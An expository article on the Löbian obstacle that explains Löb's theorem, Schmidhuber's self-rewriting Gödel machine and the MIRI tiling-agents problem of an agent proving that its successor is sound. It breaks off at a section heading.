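# The Löbian Obstacle: Why a Self-Modifying Agent Cannot Easily Trust Its Successor When Its Substrate Changes

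## Formal proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

The Löbian obstacle is a problem for self-modifying programs that take an action only after proving that it meets their standard. Such a program could replace itself with a new version that works the same way. It could approve the replacement without checking all of the new version's future actions in advance if it could prove that whatever the new version proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out that general proof unless the program reasons in a stronger theory than the new version does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). An earlier example of this kind of program is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for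 a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

The obstacle rests on a modest amount of logic, beginning with what counts as a proof.

### Theories and proofs

A formal theory consists of a precisely specified language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a machine must be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows by one of the rules. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, and the last line is a theorem. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it took ingenuity or luck, which makes proofs attractive to anyone designing a machine that has to justify its actions. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the sentence φ.

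The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, symbols for addition and multiplication, and a mark ′ that turns a number into the next one, so that 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2. (Logicians call ′ the successor function. The word "successor" has a different job in the theory of agents, so "next" will do for numbers.) A handful of basic axioms govern these symbols. To them PA adds the induction scheme, which supplies one axiom for every formula φ(x):

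φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀x φ(x)

In words, if zero has a property, and any number with the property passes it to the next, then every number has it. This gives infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a program can still check whether a given formula is one of them.

Two of the basic axioms, x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2.

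1. 0′ + 0 = 0′ (the first axiom, with 0′ for x)
2. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ (the second axiom, with 0′ for x and 0 for y)
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0′′ (line 1 put into line 2)

A fully formal version would spell out the substitutions as separate steps, but nothing else is missing.

### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

The language of PA refers only to numbers, not to sentences or proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel got around this limit by coding sentences and proofs as numbers. One such scheme assigns each symbol a number, say 1 for "0", 2 for "′", 3 for "+" and 4 for "=". It then codes a string of symbols by raising the successive primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on to those powers and multiplying the results. The sentence 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3⁴ × 5¹ = 810, and 0′ + 0′ = 0′′ becomes a number of eighteen digits. The details matter little as long as a machine can convert strings to numbers and back. A proof is a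 list of strings, so the same method can code a whole proof as one very large number.

Checking a proof now becomes a calculation. There is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the code of a correct proof of the sentence with code x. For any two particular numbers PA settles the matter, proving the formula when it holds and refuting it when it does not. The provability predicate comes from putting "there is a p" in front:

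Prov(x) is ∃p Proof(p, x)

Logicians abbreviate Prov applied to the code of φ as □φ, which is read "φ is provable". With two theories, a subscript on the box shows which one it refers to.

Most of what follows depends on the step from Proof to Prov. Proof holds when a particular number codes a proof of φ, which can be checked mechanically. Prov holds when some number codes a proof of φ, and there is no general mechanical test for this. A search through all the numbers will find a proof if there is one, but will run forever if there is none.

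The proofs below rely on three facts about □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists them in the following order, though other authors number them differently.

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. The three lines above are a proof of 1 + 1 = 2; let p be their code. PA can verify by calculation that p codes such a proof, and so PA ⊢ □(1 + 1 = 2).
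- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. One puts the two proofs end to end and adds a line.
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. If φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. This is D1 over again, except that T itself now carries out the reasoning behind it.

D1 is the rule that if PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ. It does not imply that PA proves φ → □φ, "if φ is true then it is provable", and for many sentences PA fails to prove this.

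The conditions are easy to satisfy. They can fail for Robinson arithmetic, which has the basic axioms but no induction, and *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) notes this for D3 in particular. Adding induction only for formulas of the form "there is a number such that…" is enough for all three to hold. A theory strong enough for an agent to prove general facts about how programs behave will almost certainly satisfy them.

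### Consistency and soundness

Let ⊥ stand for a plain falsehood, such as 0 = 1. A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is consistent, since ⊥ is not true, but a consistent theory may still prove other falsehoods.

Arithmetic can express the consistency of T in one sentence, ¬□⊥, which logicians write Con(T). Soundness is harder to express. One would like to write "for every sentence, if it is provable then it is true", but Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in T's language can define truth for that language. The best substitute is an infinite family of sentences, one for each φ:

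□φ → φ

This is the *soundness schema*, which logicians also call a reflection principle. Anyone who trusts T will find each of its infinitely many instances obvious. The instance for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥. Because ⊥ is refutable, this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is the consistency statement Con(T).

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns that one case. *If T is consistent, and contains enough arithmetic to satisfy the three conditions, then T does not prove Con(T).*

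The theorem also supplies an example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. The theory is PA with the added axiom □⊥, which states that PA proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it does not prove the negation of □⊥, so adding the axiom causes no contradiction, even though the axiom is false. An agent that reasoned in this theory would expect a program searching for a contradiction in PA to halt one day, and no amount of waiting would refute that expectation. Consistency alone is therefore too weak a requirement for a theory that guides action.

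### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem leaves open what happens to the rest of the schema. The answer grew out of a question that Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, call almost whimsical. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and in 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Georg Kreisel replied a year later that it depends on how one expresses provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that the sentence is always provable for any predicate that meets his conditions. He also included a more general result suggested by an anonymous referee, who was Henkin himself.

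*Löb's theorem: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.*

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves that any statement implies φ. So T proves exactly those instances of its own soundness schema whose conclusions it already proves.

The proof has a counterpart in ordinary language, which Löb also published at the referee's suggestion. Take any sentence A, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then its truth implies A, as it states, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is exactly what B states. Hence B is true, and so is A. Since A can be any sentence, the argument proves everything, so something in it must be given up. The version in arithmetic replaces truth with provability, which turns the paradox into a theorem, with □φ → φ as the extra assumption needed to complete the proof.

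The construction also needs the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves D equivalent to A applied to the code of D. People often describe D as saying of itself that it has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this description, because the lemma shows that the two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they mean the same thing, but the proof uses only the equivalence.

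We assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Applying the lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if L is provable, then φ". Every line of the table is a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | D1, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | D2, applied to line 3 |
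| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | line 4, and D2 again |
| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □L → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | line 9, and the other half of line 1 |
| 11 | □L | D1, applied to line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for any φ, true or false, and show only that a proof of L could be turned into a proof of φ. Line 8 introduces the assumption, which allows the step from "φ is provable" to φ. Line 9 is then the conditional that L expresses, so L is a theorem. L is therefore provable, which satisfies the conditional's antecedent and yields φ.

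Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking φ to be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ expresses T's consistency, so if T proves it, T also proves ⊥ and is therefore inconsistent.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and some readers find this route easier to believe. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ, and consider T + ¬φ, the theory T with ¬φ as an extra axiom. This theory proves that φ is false and therefore, by the supposition, that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to T produces no contradiction. T + ¬φ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since a contradiction from ¬φ is a proof of φ, T proves φ.

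T can prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This formula is the characteristic axiom of the modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL captures everything PA proves, in propositional terms, about its own provability predicate. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) reports proofs of both incompleteness theorems and of Solovay's theorem that the Lean 4 proof assistant has checked.

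### What the theorem forbids

PA proves the schema's instance for 1 + 1 = 2, because it proves 1 + 1 = 2. If PA is consistent, it does not prove the instance for 0 = 1. Another instance concerns Goodstein's theorem, which states that every sequence of numbers built by a certain rule eventually reaches zero. Reuben Goodstein proved the theorem in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds" either. That conditional is still true, because its first half is false.

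A reasoner working in PA can still use an actual proof of φ. It can go through the lines, each an axiom or a permitted step, and arrive at φ without any premise about the reliability of PA. In fact, for each particular number n, PA proves Proof(n, φ) → φ (writing φ for its code). If n codes a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem, and the implication follows. If it does not, PA refutes Proof(n, φ) by calculation, and the implication again follows. But unless PA proves φ already, it cannot prove the generalisation "for every p, if p codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ.

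Sergei Artemov has argued that logicians make too much of this gap, at least for consistency. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he contends that David Hilbert understood the consistency of a theory as an infinite series of statements of the form "D contains no contradiction", one for each derivation D. To prove such a series, one gives an operation that turns any D into a proof of its statement, and a proof that the operation always works. Artemov calls this a selector proof and constructs one for the consistency of PA inside PA. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because the construction does not prove the single sentence Con(PA).

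Whether this counts as a consistency proof is a philosophical dispute. The proof changes little for an agent that needs the general statement as a premise, because PA proves only that "for every D, it is *provable* that D contains no contradiction". The agent again needs the soundness schema to drop the words "it is provable that". *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) reports that T can prove the consistency of a theory W by a selector proof exactly when T ⊢ Con(T) → Con(W), and *Provability of Consistency* (2026) states that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

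Changing the provability predicate does not rescue the soundness schema if the new predicate still satisfies D1. J. Barkley Rosser devised one such predicate in 1936. It counts φ as provable only if φ has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, this picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary predicate. Rosser's predicate escapes Löb's theorem because it does not meet all three conditions. T even proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense of "provable", though the meaning of that consistency statement is doubtful. To see why the schema fails, suppose T proves P(φ) → φ for every φ, where P is any predicate that satisfies D1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R equivalent to ¬P(R). From P(R) both R and ¬P(R) would follow, so T proves ¬P(R), and hence R. By D1 it also proves P(R), so T is inconsistent.

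A consistent theory cannot have its own soundness schema among its axioms. A theory that did would prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

A theory can contain the schema for a *different* theory and still be sound. Let T* be T together with all the sentences □φ → φ, where □ still refers to provability in T. If T is sound, then so is T*, and T* proves that T is consistent. Similarly, set theory can define truth for arithmetical sentences and proves that every theorem of PA is true, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a form of induction that PA cannot justify. The soundness of PA can therefore be proved in a stronger theory, but the proof relies on that theory, which cannot prove its own soundness. An agent assessing a new version of itself that reasons in the same theory has no stronger theory to use.

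### Agents, successors and substrates

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions, and the agents of most interest here choose them based on proofs in some theory T. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, where it doesn't need to reason about its own parts. A real agent is part of the physical world it acts on, and it can change its own machinery.

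A *successor* is an agent that a parent agent builds or turns itself into. Self-modification is the special case in which the successor replaces the parent, so a program that rewrites a line of its own code raises the same kind of question as one that builds a second machine.

An agent's *substrate* is whatever carries out its reasoning, including the hardware, the interpreter that runs its code, the program that checks its proofs and the theory that the checker implements. The word is a convenient label, not an established technical term. Moving the same checker to a new processor and adding an axiom to its theory both change the substrate, though they are very different changes.

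## How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

In most learning programs, a fixed procedure written by the programmer adjusts some other part of the program. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can overwrite any of its software, including the code that decides whether to overwrite anything, but only after it has proved that the change is worth making.

### The machine and its software

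The hardware is an idealised computer with a single life, which runs through discrete cycles t = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to T. At cycle t the memory holds a string of bits s(t), the machine's state, while Env(t) stands for the state of its surroundings. A fixed rule F produces each state from the one before:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

Separate parts of the machine's state, s, hold a clock, the latest input from the environment, the current output, and the software, called p. At the first cycle, p has two main parts. The initial problem solver, e(1), interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a mediocre one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to p.

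A utility function u defines what counts as an improvement. In Schmidhuber's standard case, u(s, Env) is the expected total reward from the present cycle to the end of the machine's life. The machine may be able to increase this total by extending its life. Other utility functions would also work, such as one based on the worst case instead of the average.

The solver and the searcher share the computer's time. While the solver acts, the searcher runs a series of small programs, which Schmidhuber calls *proof techniques*. Each can write a candidate rewrite, which he calls *switchprog*, and a proof about it. A *target theorem* states that running switchprog now has higher utility than leaving p alone. If the proof ends in such a theorem, the machine runs switchprog, which may then replace the solver, the searcher or both.

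### The axioms

The proofs use a formal system A, which p contains from the start. Its axioms are of six kinds.

| Kind | What the axioms describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how the state changes from one cycle to the next | a 64-bit instruction pointer goes up by one unless a jump is due or it would overflow |
| Reward | what actions cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment | total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input reads 11 |
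| Environment | how inputs may depend on earlier outputs | inputs follow an unknown probability distribution from a given set |
| Uncertainty | ordinary arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and the handling of strings | the standard laws of probability |
| Initial state | the contents of memory at cycle 1 | bits 7 to 9 read 010 |
| Utility | the overall goal | u is the expected sum of future rewards |

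The initial-state axioms specify the machine's starting state, and the hardware axioms specify how that state changes. With the environment axioms added, the system can support proofs about what any program on the machine will do, including the proof searcher itself.

It may seem impossible for p to contain a complete description of p. A literal copy would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another, and no finite memory could hold them all. Schmidhuber's reply is that a piece of software can include a program that prints the whole of that software. The trick works even in English:

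Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following the instruction reproduces the entire line, although the quoted text is only half of it. A program can likewise reproduce its own text using a stored template and a routine that inserts the template's text into the template. The diagonal lemma relies on a similar device. The axiom scheme therefore needs only a rule for reconstructing p, not a copy of p. A proof technique can use that rule to obtain whichever bits of p it needs.

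These axioms state which bits the memory held at cycle 1. They do not state that the theorems of A are true.

### The instructions

A proof technique can read any part of s and has its own scratch area. It can work on the proof, the candidate rewrite and the switch only through six instructions.

- `get-axiom(n)` appends the nth axiom to the proof.
- `apply-rule(k, m, n)` applies the kth rule of inference to theorems m and n, and appends the result. If the rule does not fit, the machine abandons the proof technique.
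- `delete-theorem(m)` removes a theorem to free memory, after which no later step can use it.
- `set-switchprog(m, n)` copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog.
- `state2theorem(m, n)` reads bits m to n of the current state and appends their value, with the time, as a theorem.
- `check()` tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem and, if it is, starts the switch.

No instruction can add an invalid step, so the machine never has to check a finished proof. Among these instructions, `state2theorem` is unusual because it adds an observation of the machine's state to the proof, whereas a textbook proof allows only axioms and their consequences. Schmidhuber includes it because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. Reading the state can change it. The instruction pointer, for example, moves many times while the reading routine runs. `state2theorem`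 therefore first checks that the bits it reads will stay fixed, and does nothing if they might change.

Schmidhuber gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for at most 2ⁱP(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. If w needs f steps to write its proof, the search takes a number of steps proportional to f/P(w).

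The factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the task, which is why Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity. But the factor can still be enormous. A technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of ten, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as the technique itself. A Gödel machine can reduce such delays by rewriting its searcher, but it has to find the first rewrite with its original searcher.

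### The target theorem

The machine's decision comes down to one bit, *switchbit*, which starts at 0. A target theorem compares two futures that differ at time t₁ only in that bit:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as follows". The left side is the utility of running switchprog, and the right side is the utility of continuing with p, which would keep acting and searching for other rewrites. A proof of the theorem has to establish which utility is larger, but it need not calculate either one.

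The theorem specifies a particular time because finding and checking a proof takes time, and a rewrite that is useful now may be useless in an hour. When `check()` finds a target theorem, it works out whether it can still set switchbit to 1 before t₁. If it can, it does so, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to switchprog. If it cannot, the search continues.

Schmidhuber gives an example in which the proof is short. The initial solver is AIXI(t,l), Marcus Hutter's general-purpose learning agent, which has an immensely long set-up phase before it does anything. The environment gives the maximum reward for pressing a lever repeatedly. A proof technique writes a lever-pressing program into switchprog, then proves that the set-up phase yields no reward, that pressing the lever at once yields the most possible, and that no rewrite found later could make up for the delay. The target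 theorem follows, so the machine drops its set-up phase and presses the lever.

Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >. A machine using that version changes itself as soon as it proves that the change will not lower its expected utility.

### Is each rewrite globally optimal?

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine avoids getting stuck with a modest gain that rules out a larger one. That problem might be expected in a program that takes the first improvement it can find.

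*Global optimality theorem: let u be any utility function that the system can formalise, and suppose that A is consistent. If the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, then the utility of running it now is higher than the utility of waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.*

In the proof, leaving switchbit at 0 lets the searcher continue, so the utility of that option already includes the effects of every rewrite the searcher would later find and carry out. If waiting for one of those rewrites were better, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that a consistent A would not prove it.

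Schmidhuber uses the same reasoning to answer the worry that a harmless first rewrite might open the way to a destructive second one. The utility of the first rewrite includes everything that follows from it, including later rewrites. The machine also doesn't need a separate program to improve the improver, and another to improve that one, because a single target theorem covers all these levels.

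The machine's rewrites are "optimal" only in a narrow sense, because a swap that is better than the current plan may still be a poor one. Suppose an asteroid will destroy the machine unless it changes its software soon, so waiting has a utility of 0. The searcher finds a program that saves a few components, with a utility of 10. Another program would save everything, with a utility of 95, but the searcher would not reach it until after the impact. The target theorem for the first program is true, since 10 is more than 0, and the machine runs it.

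The numbers are consistent with the theorem, which compares switching only with waiting, but not with a looser reading in which the machine finds the best possible program. Schmidhuber's wording can be read either way. He describes the rewrite as "the best of all possible relevant self-changes", but adds that this is relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. With that qualification the claim is correct but fairly weak, because a worse searcher has less to gain by waiting, so a rewrite has to meet a lower standard.

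When the searcher is good, the standard is high and the machine faces the opposite difficulty. To prove a target theorem, it must show that nothing it would find later makes waiting worthwhile, which requires an upper bound on the results of its own future search. That was easy in the lever example, because no program could do better, and in the asteroid example, because there would be no later search. In less extreme cases, the machine may find a good rewrite but be unable to prove that it should stop searching.

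The theorem also requires that every target theorem A proves is true, which is a matter of soundness. Consistency is enough to guarantee this when A can settle the comparison by correct calculation, as it might for a short life in a fully predictable environment. Otherwise, a consistent system can prove a false target theorem, just as PA with the added axiom □⊥ is consistent and proves a falsehood. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to look for hidden depots. If its axioms wrongly place a depot to the north, they may still be consistent, and the robot may prove that it should rewrite itself to drive north.

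### Unprovable improvements

Schmidhuber acknowledges the design's main limitation, which is that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind cannot prove some true statements, and one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. A machine with limited time and memory also misses improvements whose proofs are too long for it.

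One objection comes from Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a function with a given property, if some computable functions have that property and others lack it. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. The machine also doesn't need a method that works for every program, since it can skip the cases it cannot settle and use those it can.

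Schmidhuber adds that where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This is less convincing, because engineers regularly adopt changes that have worked well in trials, without proof that they will keep working. Schmidhuber's earlier learning programs similarly kept a self-modification for as long as the rewards after it compared well with those before it, and otherwise undid it. He regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, but its guarantee depends on proof, so it can use such evidence only if its axioms allow a proof from it.

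Another problem is that physical hardware makes errors. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability and extend its expected utility calculation to its own components.

### What a machine might change

Within these limits, the machine can rewrite itself in many ways. It might only change the share of time that goes to the searcher. It might replace its solver with one that runs experiments, if the information seems likely to be worth the effort. It might add theorems to its axioms so that it does not have to derive them again. It might even adopt a new utility function, but only if the change scores better on the old one, so it would not switch to a function just because that function gives huge rewards for nothing.

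Small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. Schmidhuber imagines a machine controlling an agent whose fridge is empty at 8:00 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, let alone the best plan for the next day. But it can still use the relaxed target theorem to prove that the agent should set off now and leave the details until later.

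A Gödel machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. A machine in a very simple environment, where it only has to press a lever, might delete its proof searcher altogether. In many cases, however, Schmidhuber expects the searcher to survive in an improved form, with faster subroutines or a better order for trying proofs.

### Attempts to build one

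There was no working Gödel machine in 2006, as Schmidhuber acknowledged in his survey from that year, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He suggested that a practical version would depend on a careful choice of the first axioms and the first searcher. Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, writes in his notes on the design that assuming a searcher that can establish expected utilities "almost feels like cheating", because if a Gödel machine would amount to general artificial intelligence, building one must be at least as hard as building general artificial intelligence. The solver is little more than a starting point, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the searcher.

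Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with him on implementing a Gödel machine. Steunebrink was also collaborating with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published an interview with him, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). By then he had built Sleight, a system for running programs that inspect and modify themselves. It translates code from the programming language Scheme and runs it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose registers the running code can read and change. A process can therefore examine its own source code, its variables and the list of procedures it is carrying out. It can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine. Sleight can also run several processes side by side, as a Gödel machine needs for its solver and searcher, along with a scheduler that divides time between them.

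Steunebrink considered the technical problem of letting a program control when it inspects itself solved. A program that could inspect itself only at two o'clock every morning would have full access to its own code but little control over the timing. Sleight splits its work into tiny blocks and permits an interruption between any two of them. This gave about 50 million opportunities a second on an ordinary desktop computer.

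Steunebrink also had to decide what runs the interpreter. Some earlier languages were based on the idea of an endless tower of interpreters, each running on the one above it, so that a program could move up and redefine any of them. He objected that a program's meaning would then have no foundation, or would depend on itself. Sleight has a single interpreter and keeps a stack of saved interpreter states. Removing a state from the stack works like moving up a level in the tower, and adding one works like moving down, so he called the arrangement a "reflective bungalow".

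The proofs were another matter. In October 2013 construction of the Gödel machine itself was still under way, and Steunebrink was working on how to encode the rules by which Sleight executes programs inside a program that Sleight runs. Those rules were extremely simple, but he named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle. He was also unsure how existing theorem provers would cope. They generally assume that whatever they reason about stays still, whereas in a Gödel machine it is a running program that includes the prover. (The later Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the name but accepts changes on the results of tests.)

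Steunebrink thought people might have to test and correct such a program as it grew, much as they raise a child, and he did not expect it to become intelligent on its own. He was working on a quite different architecture at the same time.

### When the new program also acts on proofs

The lever-pressing rewrite is easy to justify because the new program does one thing for ever, so the machine can deduce the program's behaviour from the hardware axioms and add up the rewards. A rewrite that installs an improved searcher is much harder to assess. Its utility depends on which later rewrites the new searcher will approve, and those approvals depend on proofs that nobody has found yet.

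Schmidhuber's assurance that the first rewrite must be good for all the later ones describes what a proof would have to establish, but does not supply the proof. The machine can deduce from the new program's code that the program will make a further rewrite only if it has proved that rewrite useful. To conclude that the further rewrite *will be* useful, the machine must also infer that what the new program has proved is true, for theorems the machine has not seen. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied a related formal model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* and found that a straightforward attempt to avoid faulty reasoning at this point can leave an agent unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

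## Why an agent cannot prove that an equally strong successor is sound

A Gödel machine that installs a new proof searcher has to reason about probabilities, rewards and running times, so the source of the problem is hard to see. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a much simpler agent. Its goal G is either achieved or not, and it takes an action only after proving that the action achieves G. They refined the argument with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 and at a second workshop in April 2013.

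### Two registers

A small invented example shows the difficulty. A machine has two registers that each hold a number. An agent earns $20 if it sets them to two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, and loses $1,000 if it sets them to any other numbers. If it leaves the registers alone, it gains and loses nothing.

With these stakes a guess would have to be right more than 98% of the time to be worth making, so it is reasonable for the agent to insist on proof. Let Good(x, y) stand for the sentence "x + y = 8 and xy = 12". The agent's criterion of action is that it sets the registers to x and y only if it has proved Good(x, y) in its theory T. (For an action b in general, the sentence to prove is "if the agent does b, then G".)

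The answer is 2 and 6, in either order. Suppose the agent builds a successor to find it, perhaps because the successor is faster. Since the answer is obvious to us, we can easily compare what the successor will do with what the agent can prove about it.

### The missing step

The parent and the successor both reason in T. The parent has the successor's design in front of it, and the design includes a proof checker that controls access to the registers. They change only when the checker accepts a proof in T that the new setting is good. Let W(x, y) stand for "the successor sets the registers to x and y". By inspecting the design, the parent can prove for all x and y that

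W(x, y) → □Good(x, y)

This is a fact about a mechanism, much like the fact that a lift moves only when its doors are shut. The parent's own criterion of action requires more. Before building the successor, it has to prove that the result will be good, or at worst that the registers will stay as they are:

W(x, y) → Good(x, y)

If the parent could prove this for every pair, it would know that the successor will either earn $20 or do nothing. To get there from the fact about the mechanism, it needs

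□Good(x, y) → Good(x, y)

for each pair that the successor might choose. These are instances of the soundness schema for T, and the parent has only T to prove them in. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance only if it already proves Good(x, y) for that pair.

T proves Good(2, 6) by adding and multiplying, and the instance for 2 and 6 follows trivially. But the parent has then solved the puzzle itself, and the proof doesn't use the successor's design.

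The numbers 3 and 5 have the right sum, 8, but their product is 15, not 12. If T proved □Good(3, 5) → Good(3, 5), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 3 times 5 is 12. A consistent T therefore does not prove this implication, and the parent cannot rule out the $1,000 loss this way. If T proved the implication for all pairs, it would also prove that every pair of numbers has the sum 8 and the product 12.

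In this example, T refutes Good(3, 5) by calculation, so a proof of Good(3, 5) in T would make T inconsistent. The parent can therefore prove "if T is consistent, the successor will not choose 3 and 5". It lacks only a proof that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Consistency would not be enough for a goal such as starting a program that eventually halts, as the example of PA with the added axiom □⊥ showed.

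A successor would avoid the problem if it set the registers only after calculating that its two candidate numbers add to 8 and multiply to 12. The parent can prove in T that this machine never chooses a wrong pair, even if the parent has no idea which pair it will find. The obstacle therefore arises because the successor tests whether T *proves* that an action is good, rather than whether the action is good, and not because the parent doesn't know the answer. The registers allow a direct test, but no quick calculation can check a goal such as keeping a bridge standing for a century or ensuring that all later versions of a program behave well, and the parent builds the successor for its general ability to reason from proofs.

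### Trust without prediction

The successor in the example is no smarter than its parent, but the aim of self-improvement is to build a smarter one. MIRI's *New report* (2015) points out that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The parent must therefore reason about its successor more abstractly. This is called the *Vingean principle*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

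People manage this kind of reasoning all the time. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make against the world champion Garry Kasparov, but they concluded that it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations.

For agents that rely on proofs, the principle means that the parent may refer to the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, in statements such as "for all x and y, if the successor chooses x and y, then Good(x, y)". It may not assume that the successor will choose 2 and 6. Because of Löb's theorem, the parent can prove almost no such quantified statements about a successor that reasons in T. The parent can use the successor's proofs only for actions that the parent can itself prove good, so it has to do the thinking that it built the successor to do.

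The parent could still prove that each action on a short list is good, then build a successor that is permitted to take only those actions. That might be useful if the successor only had to choose the fastest action on the list. But the successor could never do anything the parent had not already approved.

According to MIRI, the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, also violates the Vingean principle. To compute the expected utility of building a successor, such an agent would have to calculate what the successor would do in each situation it might meet. A proof can cover all of the successor's actions without examining each one, so agents that act on proofs are a natural model for studying trust in a successor, even though the simplest version fails.

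Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also want an agent to approve successors of its own design, which in turn approve successors of that design, like tiles repeating across a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later description of research on the problem, applies the word to properties of agents. A set of properties "tiles" if, whenever both an agent and its successor have them, any self-modification will leave them unchanged. (The paper's naturalistic principle adds that an agent should judge changes to its own machinery by the same criterion as any other action.)

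The tiling principle covers even very modest changes. Most useful edits to a large program leave nearly all of it as it was. If a parent that reasons in T wants to fix a slow subroutine or replace itself with an exact copy, its successor will still reason in T. In either case, the parent cannot approve the successor if approval requires proving that the successor's proofs are sound in general.

### Starting with a stronger theory

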